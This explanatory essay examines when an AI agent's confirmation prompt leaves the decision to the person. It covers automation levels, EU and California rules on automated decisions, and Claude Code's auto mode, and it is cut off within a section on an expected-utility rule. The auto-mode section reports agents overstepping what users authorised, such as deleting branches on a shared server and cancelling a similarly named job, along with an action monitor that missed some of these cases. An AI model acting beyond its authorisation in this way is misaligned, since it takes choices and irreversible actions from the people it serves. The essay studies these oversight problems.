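# Human confirmation of AI actions: when assistance becomes deciding for the person

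## How AI systems ask for confirmation, and what it means to decide

Many AI systems now act on a person's behalf and ask for permission along the way. A travel assistant fills in a booking and shows a Confirm button, a coding tool asks before it deletes a file, and an email program drafts a reply and waits for someone to press Send. A confirmation is a person's yes or no to something an AI system proposes, given before the proposal takes effect. The person formally has the last word, but by the time the system asks, it has usually collected the options, compared them and picked one, so it isn't obvious how much of the decision is left to the person.

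Suppose someone tells an AI system, "Book me a train to Thursday's meeting." The meeting starts at eleven in another city, and the system can read the person's calendar, search timetables and pay for tickets.

### Seven ways to book a train

In the least automated case, the software lists every train that morning, with times and prices, and the person compares them, picks one and buys the ticket. The software has decided very little, but it did fix the destination when it took "Thursday's meeting" to mean the eleven o'clock entry in the calendar.

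An AI system may show the person three trains. The person still chooses, but the system has already decided which trains are sensible, perhaps by dropping any that leave before seven or involve a change. Someone who would have got up early to save £40 never learns about the 6:10.

Suppose instead that the system recommends one train, the 8:15, and shows the others if the person taps to see them. The person can follow or ignore the recommendation, and still has to buy the ticket themselves. But the system has now ranked the trains, and any comparison the person makes starts from its pick.

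In the fourth form of confirmation, the system has already filled in the booking form with the 8:15 train and put a Confirm button under it. The train is a default, the option that takes effect if the person changes nothing. The fare type, seat and payment card are also defaults, though the person may not think of them as choices. The person is asked only for a yes or no, and to get a different train they must first notice that there is something to change.

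Next, the system announces that it will book the 8:15 in ten minutes unless the person cancels. Silence now counts as a yes, and the person can choose whether to object only if they look at their phone in time.

A system that makes a booking before reporting it has already decided on the purchase. The person can only choose whether to undo it and pay any cancellation fee. The report may be a single line or a trace, which is a step-by-step account of what the software did. Anyone who later wants to know who chose a particular booking would need a decision record, which stores what the system proposed, what the person saw and answered, and what happened next.

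Finally, the system can book the train without telling the traveller, who later finds the charge on a card statement. The traveller chose to ask for a train and had earlier chosen to give the system access to their calendar and card, but the system decided everything else about the journey.

### Agents, prompts and guesses

Most of these forms require an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or email. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that how independently an agent works is separate from how capable it is. The same model might only list trains or also buy tickets, depending on what its developers allow. The paper describes five roles for the user, from operator (who directs everything) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer (who can only watch or switch the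 agent off).

For confirmation, the difference between consultant and approver matters most. In the paper's running example, an agent writes a research report. If the user is a consultant, the agent may ask what the report should look like. If the user is an approver, the agent has already picked a casual, bullet-pointed format and asks the user to approve it. In the train example, the agent would ask a consultant "do you mind changing trains?" before the search, and ask an approver "confirm the 8:15?" after it. Only the earlier question collects a preference while it can still shape the selection.

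An approval prompt is a message in which an agent asks permission to take a specific action. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, looked at 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 use these prompts. A single coding request can trigger dozens of them, and the loss of attention from answering so many is called approval fatigue.

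Agents need to ask partly because people's requests are imprecise. "Book me a train" leaves out the price limit, the return journey and whether the traveller would rather arrive an hour early than risk being late. The system fills these gaps with inferred intent, which is what it concludes the person wants beyond what they said. Wang and colleagues argue that no model, however capable, can infer some of the missing facts, because they lie in the person's circumstances. They conclude that intent is more reliable when people express it directly, by writing rules or approving actions, than when a model infers it.

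That seems right for a rule the person writes. An approval is less straightforward because the system inferred the proposal, so saying yes expresses the person's intent only to the extent that they check the inference.

### The levels of automation

The list of seven has a precursor in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which studied remote-controlled underwater vehicles and set out ten levels of automation, from the human doing everything to the computer doing everything. Nobody could yet build a fully autonomous undersea robot, so Sheridan and Verplank wanted to describe the useful levels in between. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) added a distinction between four kinds of function: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.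 A system can have a high level of automation for one function and a low level for another. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own agents by risk, starts its history of autonomy levels with the 1978 scale and adopts the five user roles of Feng and colleagues.

The forms of train booking fall on the ten levels roughly as follows.

| Form of help | Level | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
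|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists all trains | 2 | System | Person | Person | Person |
| Shows three | 3 | System | Shared | Person, among three | Person |
| Recommends one | 4 | System | System | Person, on advice | Person |
| Preselects one above Confirm | 5 | System | System | System, person can refuse | System, after a yes |
| Books unless cancelled | 6 | System | System | System, person can refuse | System, after a silence |
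| Books and reports | 7 | System | System | System | System |
| Books without reporting | 8 to 10 | System | System | System | System |

When an AI system picks a train and asks the person to press Confirm, it has largely made the choice, even though it won't spend money without the person's approval. That approval step makes the system's role look smaller than it is. Rating its automation with a single number from one to ten hides the difference between how much it controls the choice and how much it controls the purchase.

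Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argue in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that fetching options may carry more power than selecting one, if the software that fetches them can also filter them and the person has no other way to know what the options are. They attribute much of the trouble with the scale to later simplification. The 1978 original was a three-page table that tracked separately who requests options, who gets them, who selects, who approves, who starts the action and who tells whom about it. It also covered only "a single elemental decisive step". Booking a train takes several such steps, so one screen can be at level 5 for the train and level 8 for a non-refundable fare, if the fare conditions appear only when the traveller asks for them.

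People have worried most about the influence of a ranking or a single suggestion when the choice is a weapon's target. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* adapt the levels to weapons. They call a ranked list of targets particularly problematic, because operators short of time may take the top one, and they reject outright a design in which the computer picks a target and the operator approves it. Their reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. They cite an experiment by Cummings in which operators used this kind of control to supervise Tomahawk missiles in flight, and became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong.

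The step from level 5 to level 6 makes a different change, to what happens if the person does nothing. In the usual terms, as given in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person is *in* the loop when approving each decision, *on* the loop when monitoring and stepping in, and *over* the loop when setting objectives and reviewing results in aggregate. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) redefine the difference between "in" and "on" by the person's causal role. Under an approval requirement, nothing happens without the person, whereas a veto window lets the process run by itself unless the person diverts it. If the traveller falls asleep, a system with a Confirm button buys no ticket, but a system with a ten-minute veto window buys one when the window closes.

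Requiring confirmation stops an AI system from buying things on its own, which may be what matters most to anyone worried about runaway purchases. But it reveals little about whether the traveller or the system chose the train, since a traveller who spent an hour with the timetable and one who pressed Confirm in a lift have both met the requirement. Baum and Laux accept that a compulsory sign-off can still block an action however routine it becomes, but also that being able to block it is usually not enough for effective oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes keeping a human *in* the loop as the strongest and slowest form of control, one that degrades into rubber-stamping as volume rises.

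### The counterfactual test

Decision support is help that leaves the person to compare the options and choose. Decision substitution occurs when the system's selection settles the outcome, even though a person formally accepts it. For example, a plain list of trains is support, while booking a train without asking is outright delegation, because nobody accepts anything. The cases in between are harder to classify, and the same Confirm screen can be support for one traveller and substitution for another.

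One test of whether a confirmation is a decision is whether the person would have approved a materially different proposal just as readily. Suppose the form had shown the 7:05 instead of the 8:15, and the 7:05 required a change and cost £30 more. If the traveller would have pressed Confirm anyway, pressing it did nothing to select the 8:15. If the traveller would have stopped to look for something better, confirming the 8:15 reflected a judgement about the train. A difference is material if it concerns something this person cares about, which a different seat in the same carriage usually doesn't.

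Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that every consequential choice in delegated work should come with a statement of what would have changed it, in a form that a third party can check. For example, "Yes, because it gets in before half past ten" implies a no to anything later. Without such a statement, an outsider cannot tell the decision from a rubber stamp. This criterion is similar to the counterfactual test but applies to what is on record, whereas the counterfactual test is about how the person would have responded, even if nobody wrote down why.

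People often make only part of a decision. Someone who would refuse any train that arrives after eleven, but would take anything earlier, has decided to be on time and left the rest to the software. People are also inconsistent even without a machine, so whether they are deciding depends more on how they tend to respond than on one careless click. If travellers approved well-chosen trains 95 times in 100 and plainly worse ones 93 times in 100, the software's proposal would almost entirely determine which train they took. The blogger benjosaur, who builds AI tools in government, similarly cautions in *Does the human still make the decision?* that a different result does not by itself show that people lost agency, since different people would have reached different results anyway.

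The test also has to cover the steps before the last screen. benjosaur's main argument is that earlier steps fix the scope of the "final" decision. In the example given, software sorts thousands of public responses to a government consultation into themes. Officials then deliberate properly and choose a policy, but they work from an account of the responses that the sorting partly shaped. The traveller choosing among three trains shortlisted by software is in the same position. They may weigh the three with care and would certainly notice a bad one, but if the software had shown a different three, they would probably have chosen from those just as contentedly.

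Indifference is a difficulty for the test. A traveller who doesn't care whether they catch the 8:15 or the 8:45 will approve either. The test would count this as substitution, even though the traveller had no preference to override. It also can't distinguish not caring from not knowing, since the two trains look equally good to someone who hasn't seen that one of the tickets is non-refundable.

Trust is a harder problem, because following an adviser without checking can be sensible. In *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flight-monitoring task. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Six of the aid's directives were wrong and were contradicted by instruments that the students knew were always accurate. Students with the aid followed 3.92 of the six on average, and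 nearly a quarter followed all six. When the aid failed to announce an event, they were also more likely to miss it than students without the aid. Yet across all 100 events they responded correctly to 88.67 on average, compared with 83.68 for students without the aid.

The same readiness to follow the aid therefore accompanied both better overall results and clear mistakes. The counterfactual test can detect that readiness but not whether the trust behind it was deserved. A traveller who checked the assistant's choices for a year, found them good and now approves them without reading arguably did decide, but earlier. A quick answer is not evidence of thoughtlessness either, because a one-word approval can follow real deliberation, as Lumbroso points out.

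The test works better if it uses a proposal the person would regret, rather than one that is merely different. Someone who would be content with either of two good trains then passes, and so does someone who trusts the system but would still notice a ticket to the wrong city. Someone who has good reason never to check will still fail. In that case, the test shows that the system selected the train, but not whether anything was wrong with that.

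People who accept all of this still disagree about how to divide decisions between the person and the system. One view is that a person must make every consequential choice and the system should only support them. A second would let systems act on inferred intent and ask only about exceptions, with an automated action check, a separate model, deciding which actions may go ahead without asking. A third has the person decide earlier, through plans, checkpoints and standing rules. A standing rule permits or prohibits a whole class of actions in advance, such as "never book anything before seven". A fourth would redesign the systems around human judgment. One reason is that approval requests blur the line between user and overseer, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) puts it. Another is what Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation, that it leaves people the hardest parts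 of a job and less practice at them.

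## The view that a person must make every consequential choice

If a person must make every consequential choice, an AI system can still gather facts, add up figures and point out what someone has missed, but it shouldn't present an answer that needs only a signature. People who hold this view don't usually mind if software picks a train seat, but they object to it making choices that matter a great deal to somebody, who often isn't the person approving them.

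Suppose a self-employed plumber asks a bank for €9,000 to replace a van. A credit agency's software produces a low score, the bank's software fills in a refusal, and a clerk signs it. Unlike the traveller who confirmed the 8:15 for their own morning, the clerk is confirming a decision about another person's livelihood, and the plumber never sees the clerk's screen.

### Why it should be a person

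On this view, the bank owes the plumber a person who is responsible for the refusal. Software can generate reasons, but it has nothing to lose by being wrong, and the plumber can't reproach it for carelessness. A clerk can listen, change their mind and take the blame. This argument doesn't depend on the clerk making fewer mistakes than the software.

Holding a bank clerk responsible for a decision requires the clerk to have made it, since a clerk who signs whatever appears is taking the blame for a choice they didn't make. Alternatively, companies already answer for outcomes that no employee chose, such as a faulty kettle, and a bank could answer for its software in the same way, with someone on hand to explain or reverse a refusal. Defenders of human choice can reply that an appeal only helps people who have the time and confidence to bring one.

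Some choices also seem worth making oneself, even badly. In *The Significance of Choice* (1988), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon says he wants to choose his own furniture and write his own lectures, though a decorator or a talented graduate student might do better. He wants the results to reflect his taste and judgement, and he feels this more strongly about his career and how he lives. This is a good reason not to let an AI system choose someone's career for them. But it gives the clerk no special claim to decide the plumber's loan, and few people care whether a fare type reflects their taste or judgement.

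The most practical reason is that a person can weigh facts the system lacks. The plumber may have missed payments two years ago while in hospital, and may have a signed contract for next year's work that doesn't appear on any credit file. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez describe a real case in *Autonomy by Design* (2025). NarxCare is software that predicts whether a patient asking for opioids might be addicted. It screens the patient's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. A doctor can ask whether a purchase was for a pet. However, doctors who prescribe more than the software advises may be labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licences, so a doctor who knows about the pet may still follow the software's advice.

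The extra fact therefore helps only if the person is free to act on it. This reason also weakens as systems get better at prompting people for information, since the bank's software could request the contract from the plumber.

### Losing a skill and losing one's own values

Buijsman and colleagues focus mainly on the people who use decision support, such as doctors or clerks. They divide a person's autonomy in a particular field into two parts, skilled competence and authenticity. Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgements in that field, and authenticity requires that the values behind those judgements are the person's own.

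Competence can fade with disuse. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers and about how to do tasks unaided as they relied more on AI. In another study, students reviewing each other's work gave worse feedback after losing an AI tool that had been prompting them. But Buijsman and colleagues don't regard every such loss as a problem. A programmer who can no longer write certain code alone may be better off overall if programmer and assistant together produce better code.

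Their evidence on values includes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant biased for or against it. Those people tended to write posts that matched the assistant's bias and to lean the same way when later asked for their own opinion. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it didn't.

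The experiment measured opinions on one topic, soon after one task. Buijsman and colleagues infer that repeated use could shift people's values over years, which is plausible but goes well beyond that result. Their reason for worrying more about values than about skills doesn't depend on how common such shifts are. A lost skill is fairly easy to notice and may come back once the person works without the system, but a person with a shifted value now judges everything partly by the new value, including the shift itself, which makes the shift harder to notice.

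Suppose the credit score penalises irregular income, and after two years the clerk has come to think people with irregular incomes are unreliable. The clerk would keep refusing plumbers even if the bank switched the software off. They would even pass the counterfactual test from the previous section, because they would object to any proposal that broke the standard they had absorbed. Requiring a person to choose, with software only advising, doesn't prevent this, because it was the advice that changed the clerk.

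### When a credit score is the decision

European law has had to define how much human involvement is enough. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An obvious way to get around the word "solely" is to have a person sign off on the decision.

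The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) narrowed that loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people by predicting that they will behave as others with similar characteristics did. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

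The CJEU held that the score itself was a decision under Article 22 if it played "a determining role" in granting credit. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse. The judges also worried that applicants would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. An applicant couldn't then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which hadn't decided, and the bank couldn't give one, because it generally doesn't know how the score works.

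Like the counterfactual test, the judgment therefore treats the influence of a proposal as more important than who formally accepts it. But the two can give different results. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. A high rate of agreement could mean that banks follow the score blindly, or that they check it carefully and find it is usually right. The counterfactual test distinguishes these cases, because a careful bank would reject a clearly wrong score. The CJEU didn't have to distinguish them, because the German court's question already assumed that the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

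The case also involved two companies, an agency that calculated the credit score and a lender that refused the loan. If a bank runs its own scoring software, the dispute is more likely to be about whether its clerk did enough to keep the decision from being "solely" automated. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 say that a token gesture isn't enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

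Article 22 falls well short of guaranteeing that a person makes each consequential choice. The CJEU described it as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. But a company may automate a decision if that is necessary for a contract, if national or EU law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. So someone who ticks a consent box may get an automated decision that no human reviews unless they ask.

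The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the proposal would move away from a general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early draft by the member states that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position isn't law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). For now, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment still apply.

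### Making oversight possible, and requiring it

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. A bank that uses such a system must also assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most systems, though, Article 14 doesn't require a person to make or approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

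A bank could therefore meet Article 14 with a clerk who can override the score but never does, so in that respect the article protects a person's ability to decide more than it ensures that a person decides.

It doesn't yet apply to the plumber's loan in any case. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as employment, education and credit assessment, as listed in the National Law Review. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The reasons given in its preamble are delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Under the regulation, a private bank that puts a scoring system into service before December 2027 will have to comply only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended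 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change.

California comes closest to describing what a reviewer must do. In 2025 its privacy agency finished rules on automated decision-making that cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. The rules apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. To count as involved, a human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. If any of the three is missing, the business must give people notice and information about the technology, and in many cases a way to opt out.

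Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Many bank loans will be exempt, however, because California's privacy statute excludes personal information that a federal financial-privacy law already covers. The definition is a useful test even where it isn't binding.

### One refusal, signed by a clerk

Suppose the clerk has forty files to sign before lunch. The plumber's file shows a score, the word "Refuse" in red and a signature box. The clerk understands the score and is allowed to overrule it, but looks at nothing else and signs after twenty seconds.

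| Rule | What it depends on | This refusal | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | How strongly the lender relies on the score | The score is the decision, if the bank nearly always follows it | Now |
| AI Act Article 14 | Whether the clerk could understand and override the system | Possibly compliant | From 2 December 2027, for new or significantly changed systems |
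| California's rules | What the clerk understood, examined and could change | No human involvement, because the clerk examined nothing else | By 1 January 2027, with many bank loans exempt |

Now suppose the clerk opens the plumber's bank statements, sees the gap in payments, phones to ask about it and hears about the hospital. The clerk still refuses, because the plumber's other debts are too large. Under California's definition a person has now made the decision, though the outcome is the same. Under SCHUFA, if the bank follows low scores in almost every other case, the agency's score may still count as a decision despite the clerk's careful phone call, and the plumber may still be entitled to an explanation from the agency.

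That seems right to the extent that these rules protect different things. The clerk's phone call serves the plumber's interest in having a person consider the case, but not their separate interest in finding out how the agency reached a number that other banks will also see.

In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests a stricter starting point. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding and set up oversight accordingly. The EDPS offers this as practical advice, not as legal interpretation. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers formally decided who went to a rehabilitation programme, but in practice they often followed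 the tool. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions like these.

The presumption has an advantage over a rule that looks at each signature, because the bank would have to show that its clerks are really deciding. The plumber wouldn't have to prove anything about the clerk's review, which would be hard to do without seeing how long the clerk spent on the file.

### What the clerk is for

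In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price object to how lawmakers add people to automated decisions. They cite a count of more than forty government policies that require some human oversight or involvement. They call the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers notice something software does badly, add a person who is supposed to do it well, and assume the pair will have the strengths of both. But the pair may have the weaknesses of both, with a person too slow to keep up with the software and too dependent on it to correct it.

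There is evidence that people miss a system's errors, but it is also possible that nobody has worked out what the person is there to do. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

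Law can make this worse by rewarding the mere presence of a person. Crootof and colleagues list regulatory arbitrage, or arranging one's affairs to fall under a lighter rule, among the ways law encourages companies to keep people in the loop. For example, a rule that covers only fully automated decisions gives a bank a reason to hire someone to sign off on what its software decides.

They take no position on whether people or algorithms should make any particular decision. They argue that a legislature that wants a person involved should specify why, then regulate the whole arrangement, including the software, the training and the workplace. They distinguish nine roles for that person: correcting errors, keeping things working when the system fails, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of those affected, carrying the responsibility, standing in for human values, slowing the process down,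 keeping a job in human hands, and connecting the system with its users.

The bank's clerk would do a different job in each of these roles. A clerk who corrects errors needs the plumber's accounts and enough practice to read them. If the clerk is there for the plumber's dignity, talking with the plumber before the refusal matters more than skill with spreadsheets. A clerk who is there only to carry the responsibility just has to sign the form, so a bank left to choose would be tempted by that role. Critics call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame when something else fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

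In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) try to make the differences exact using oracle machines, a concept from computability theory. An oracle machine is an idealised computer that can pause to ask an outside source a question, and here the person is that source. A question counts as a real query only if different answers could lead to different possible outputs, so merely being able to stop the machine doesn't count.

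This gives three basic arrangements. If the system asks no real queries, the person is doing "trivial monitoring". If it asks one real query at the end and the answer becomes the result, the person performs an "endpoint action". If it can ask more than one, with no fixed limit, the arrangement is an "involved interaction". In their example, a driver who can accept or reject a single route is only monitoring, while a driver who picks from several routes performs an endpoint action. A driver who helps settle the destination, timing and stops is in an involved interaction.

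By this standard, a clerk who can only sign a refusal or halt it is doing trivial monitoring, however long they think about it. A clerk who can choose between refusing, lending the full €9,000 and offering €5,000 contributes to the result. Chiodo and colleagues argue that Article 22 and Article 14 oversimplify these arrangements. Their scheme would let a legislature require a particular arrangement, which is more precise than requiring "human oversight".

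Requiring a person to make every consequential choice wouldn't be enough on its own, because the requirement covers what the person's answers can do, not whether the person has any basis for them. The number of questions isn't a reliable guide either. According to the paper, twenty yes-or-no questions are formally equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (over a million) options, but a person could work through the questions and not the list.

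The scheme also shows that two reasons for requiring human choice conflict. Chiodo and colleagues find that the more often a person and a machine pass work back and forth, the easier the result is to explain, but the harder it is to say who is responsible for it. Getting the clerk to weigh facts that the software lacks therefore calls for many exchanges, while giving the plumber one identifiable person to blame calls for a single clear choice at the end.

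The legal scholars' reply therefore successfully defends the view only if lawmakers say which of its reasons they are acting on, and if somebody pays for the longer reviews. A clerk who spends half an hour on each file instead of twenty seconds takes ninety times as long. The bank must then hire many more clerks, lend to fewer people, or decide which refusals should get the half-hour review.

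## The view that systems should act on inferred intent and ask only about exceptions

People who want AI systems to act on inferred intent think a system should do what the person most likely wants without asking, and ask only about actions that are unusual, costly or hard to undo. They argue that people don't have enough attention to review every action.

Suppose the manager of a small charity tells an agent to "clear out the old files on the shared drive". The agent opens 600 documents, moves 300 of them to an archive and finds a folder called "Grants 2019 (old)", which it could delete. If it asked before every step, the manager would have to answer about 900 questions, and the one about the grants folder would look like the rest. If it asked only about deleting the folder, the manager would be more likely to look inside and remember that an auditor still needs the receipts.

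### Why an agent might ask less

Each question takes some of the manager's time and attention. Programmers who use Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, say yes to 97% of its approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through without reading. A quarter of interactive sessions also started with permission checks turned off entirely, so for many programmers the realistic choice was between fewer questions and none.

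Most of what agents do is fairly harmless, too. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a Claude model rated nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, looked irreversible. That is still one in 125, and a long task can involve more than 125 actions. A reversible action can also do damage if nobody notices in time to reverse it.

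Supporters add that people oversee an agent better by watching it and intervening when needed than by approving every action. This only works if they can intervene. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, found documented ways to pause or stop the agent in 20 of them. In five, users couldn't easily intervene between sending a request and getting the result.

### How auto mode works

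Claude Code's auto mode puts this view into practice. An automated check on the AI's actions replaces most of the approvals that the programmer used to give. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version.

Many actions don't go through the check. The agent can read and search files because that changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the programmer can review and undo those edits later. Permissions the programmer set up earlier still apply, unless they are so broad that they would let almost any command through.

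Most other actions go to the check, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A fast first pass is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower pass reasons about the same material and makes the final decision. The check receives the programmer's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might affect the result.

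The check has to establish whether the person authorised an action, not just whether the action would help with the task. Anything the agent chose counts as unauthorised until the person says otherwise. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of code. The agent tried to delete versions on a shared server, although the person may have meant only those on their own machine. In another, a person said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's. Anthropic designed auto mode to block both actions.

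After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the programmer for the go-ahead. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the programmer for approval. The coding tool Cursor has a similar system. Cursor's *Auto review* reports that its check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

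In tests, the early version of auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the person wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the person had agreed to it. For example, someone who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. The check was therefore weakest at inferring consent, which is what this view relies on most.

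Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. The independent developer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly approving actions, but notes that it missed 11% of dangerous commands in a later Anthropic test.

The check also covers less than a person could. It might stop the charity's agent from deleting the grants folder, but it would presumably let the agent sort an archive by date when the manager wanted it sorted by funder. Sorting by date isn't dangerous, but the agent has made a choice that the manager might have wanted to make.

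Until August 2026, individual users had to turn auto mode on. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Large organisations on the Enterprise plan would get an email before the change applied to them.

### What people do with experience

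Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy predates these changes, so Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

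Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but by monitoring the agent instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Someone who no longer approves each step can only stop a mistake once the agent has begun making it, so some actions they would have refused beforehand become interruptions. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been keener on autonomy from the start. The rates don't show whether anyone interrupted at the right moment.

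The agent also stopped itself, and on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation. A choice between approaches probably gives people more to decide than an approval prompt, because it comes while the agent can still take either path. However, Anthropic warns that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong times.

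Anthropic, which sells these agents, argues that laws should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action. Its evidence comes mostly from programming, where people can test the result, but a charity has no such test for whether its agent deleted the right folder.

### What developers tell their models

How often an agent asks also depends on how its developer has told it to handle gaps in a request. In the October 2025 version of its published instructions, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells models to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. It also tells them to control side effects and stay within bounds, so that mistakes do less damage. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents should fill in missing details themselves.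 If the charity's manager doesn't say what to call the archive, the agent should pick a name.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell and Carlsmith describe the character and behaviour the company wants its models to have. They write that being helpful doesn't mean "naive instruction-following" and should reflect care for people's deeper interests and intentions. They also write that Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several. Anthropic also says it trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous.

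A system has to infer more when it considers people's deeper interests. The manager asked for old files to be deleted but also has an interest in passing the audit, so an agent acting on that interest might keep a folder the manager wanted to delete. Under the constitution, Claude should treat people as adults who can determine what is good for them, which guards against this to some extent.

The terms "as appropriate" and "ambiguous" don't define how unsure a model should be before asking, but a much older proposal is more exact.

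### The expected-utility rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that worked inside Microsoft's email software. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something because of it. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar with its best guess filled in.

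Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility for the user, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Let *p* be the probability that the person wants the action. If B is the benefit of a wanted action and C the harm of an unwanted one, acting is better than doing nothing when *p* is greater than C / (B + C). If the system can also ask, there are usually two thresholds for *p*. The system does nothing below the lower one, acts above the upper one and asks in between.

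The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that deleting a folder the manager wants gone is worth 10 points, deleting one the manager needs costs 90, leaving the folder alone is worth 0, and answering a question costs 2. The expected values are then:

- Acting: 10*p* − 90(1 − *p*), or 100*p* − 90
- Asking a manager who always answers correctly: 10*p* − 2
- Doing nothing: 0

Asking is best when *p* lies between 0.20 and 0.978. The agent should ask even if it is 97% sure, because a wrong deletion does so much more harm than a question.

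Suppose the manager still approves every right proposal but also approves half of the wrong ones. Asking is then worth 10*p* − 45(1 − *p*) − 2, or 55*p* − 47, and is the best option only when *p* is between about 0.855 and 0.956.

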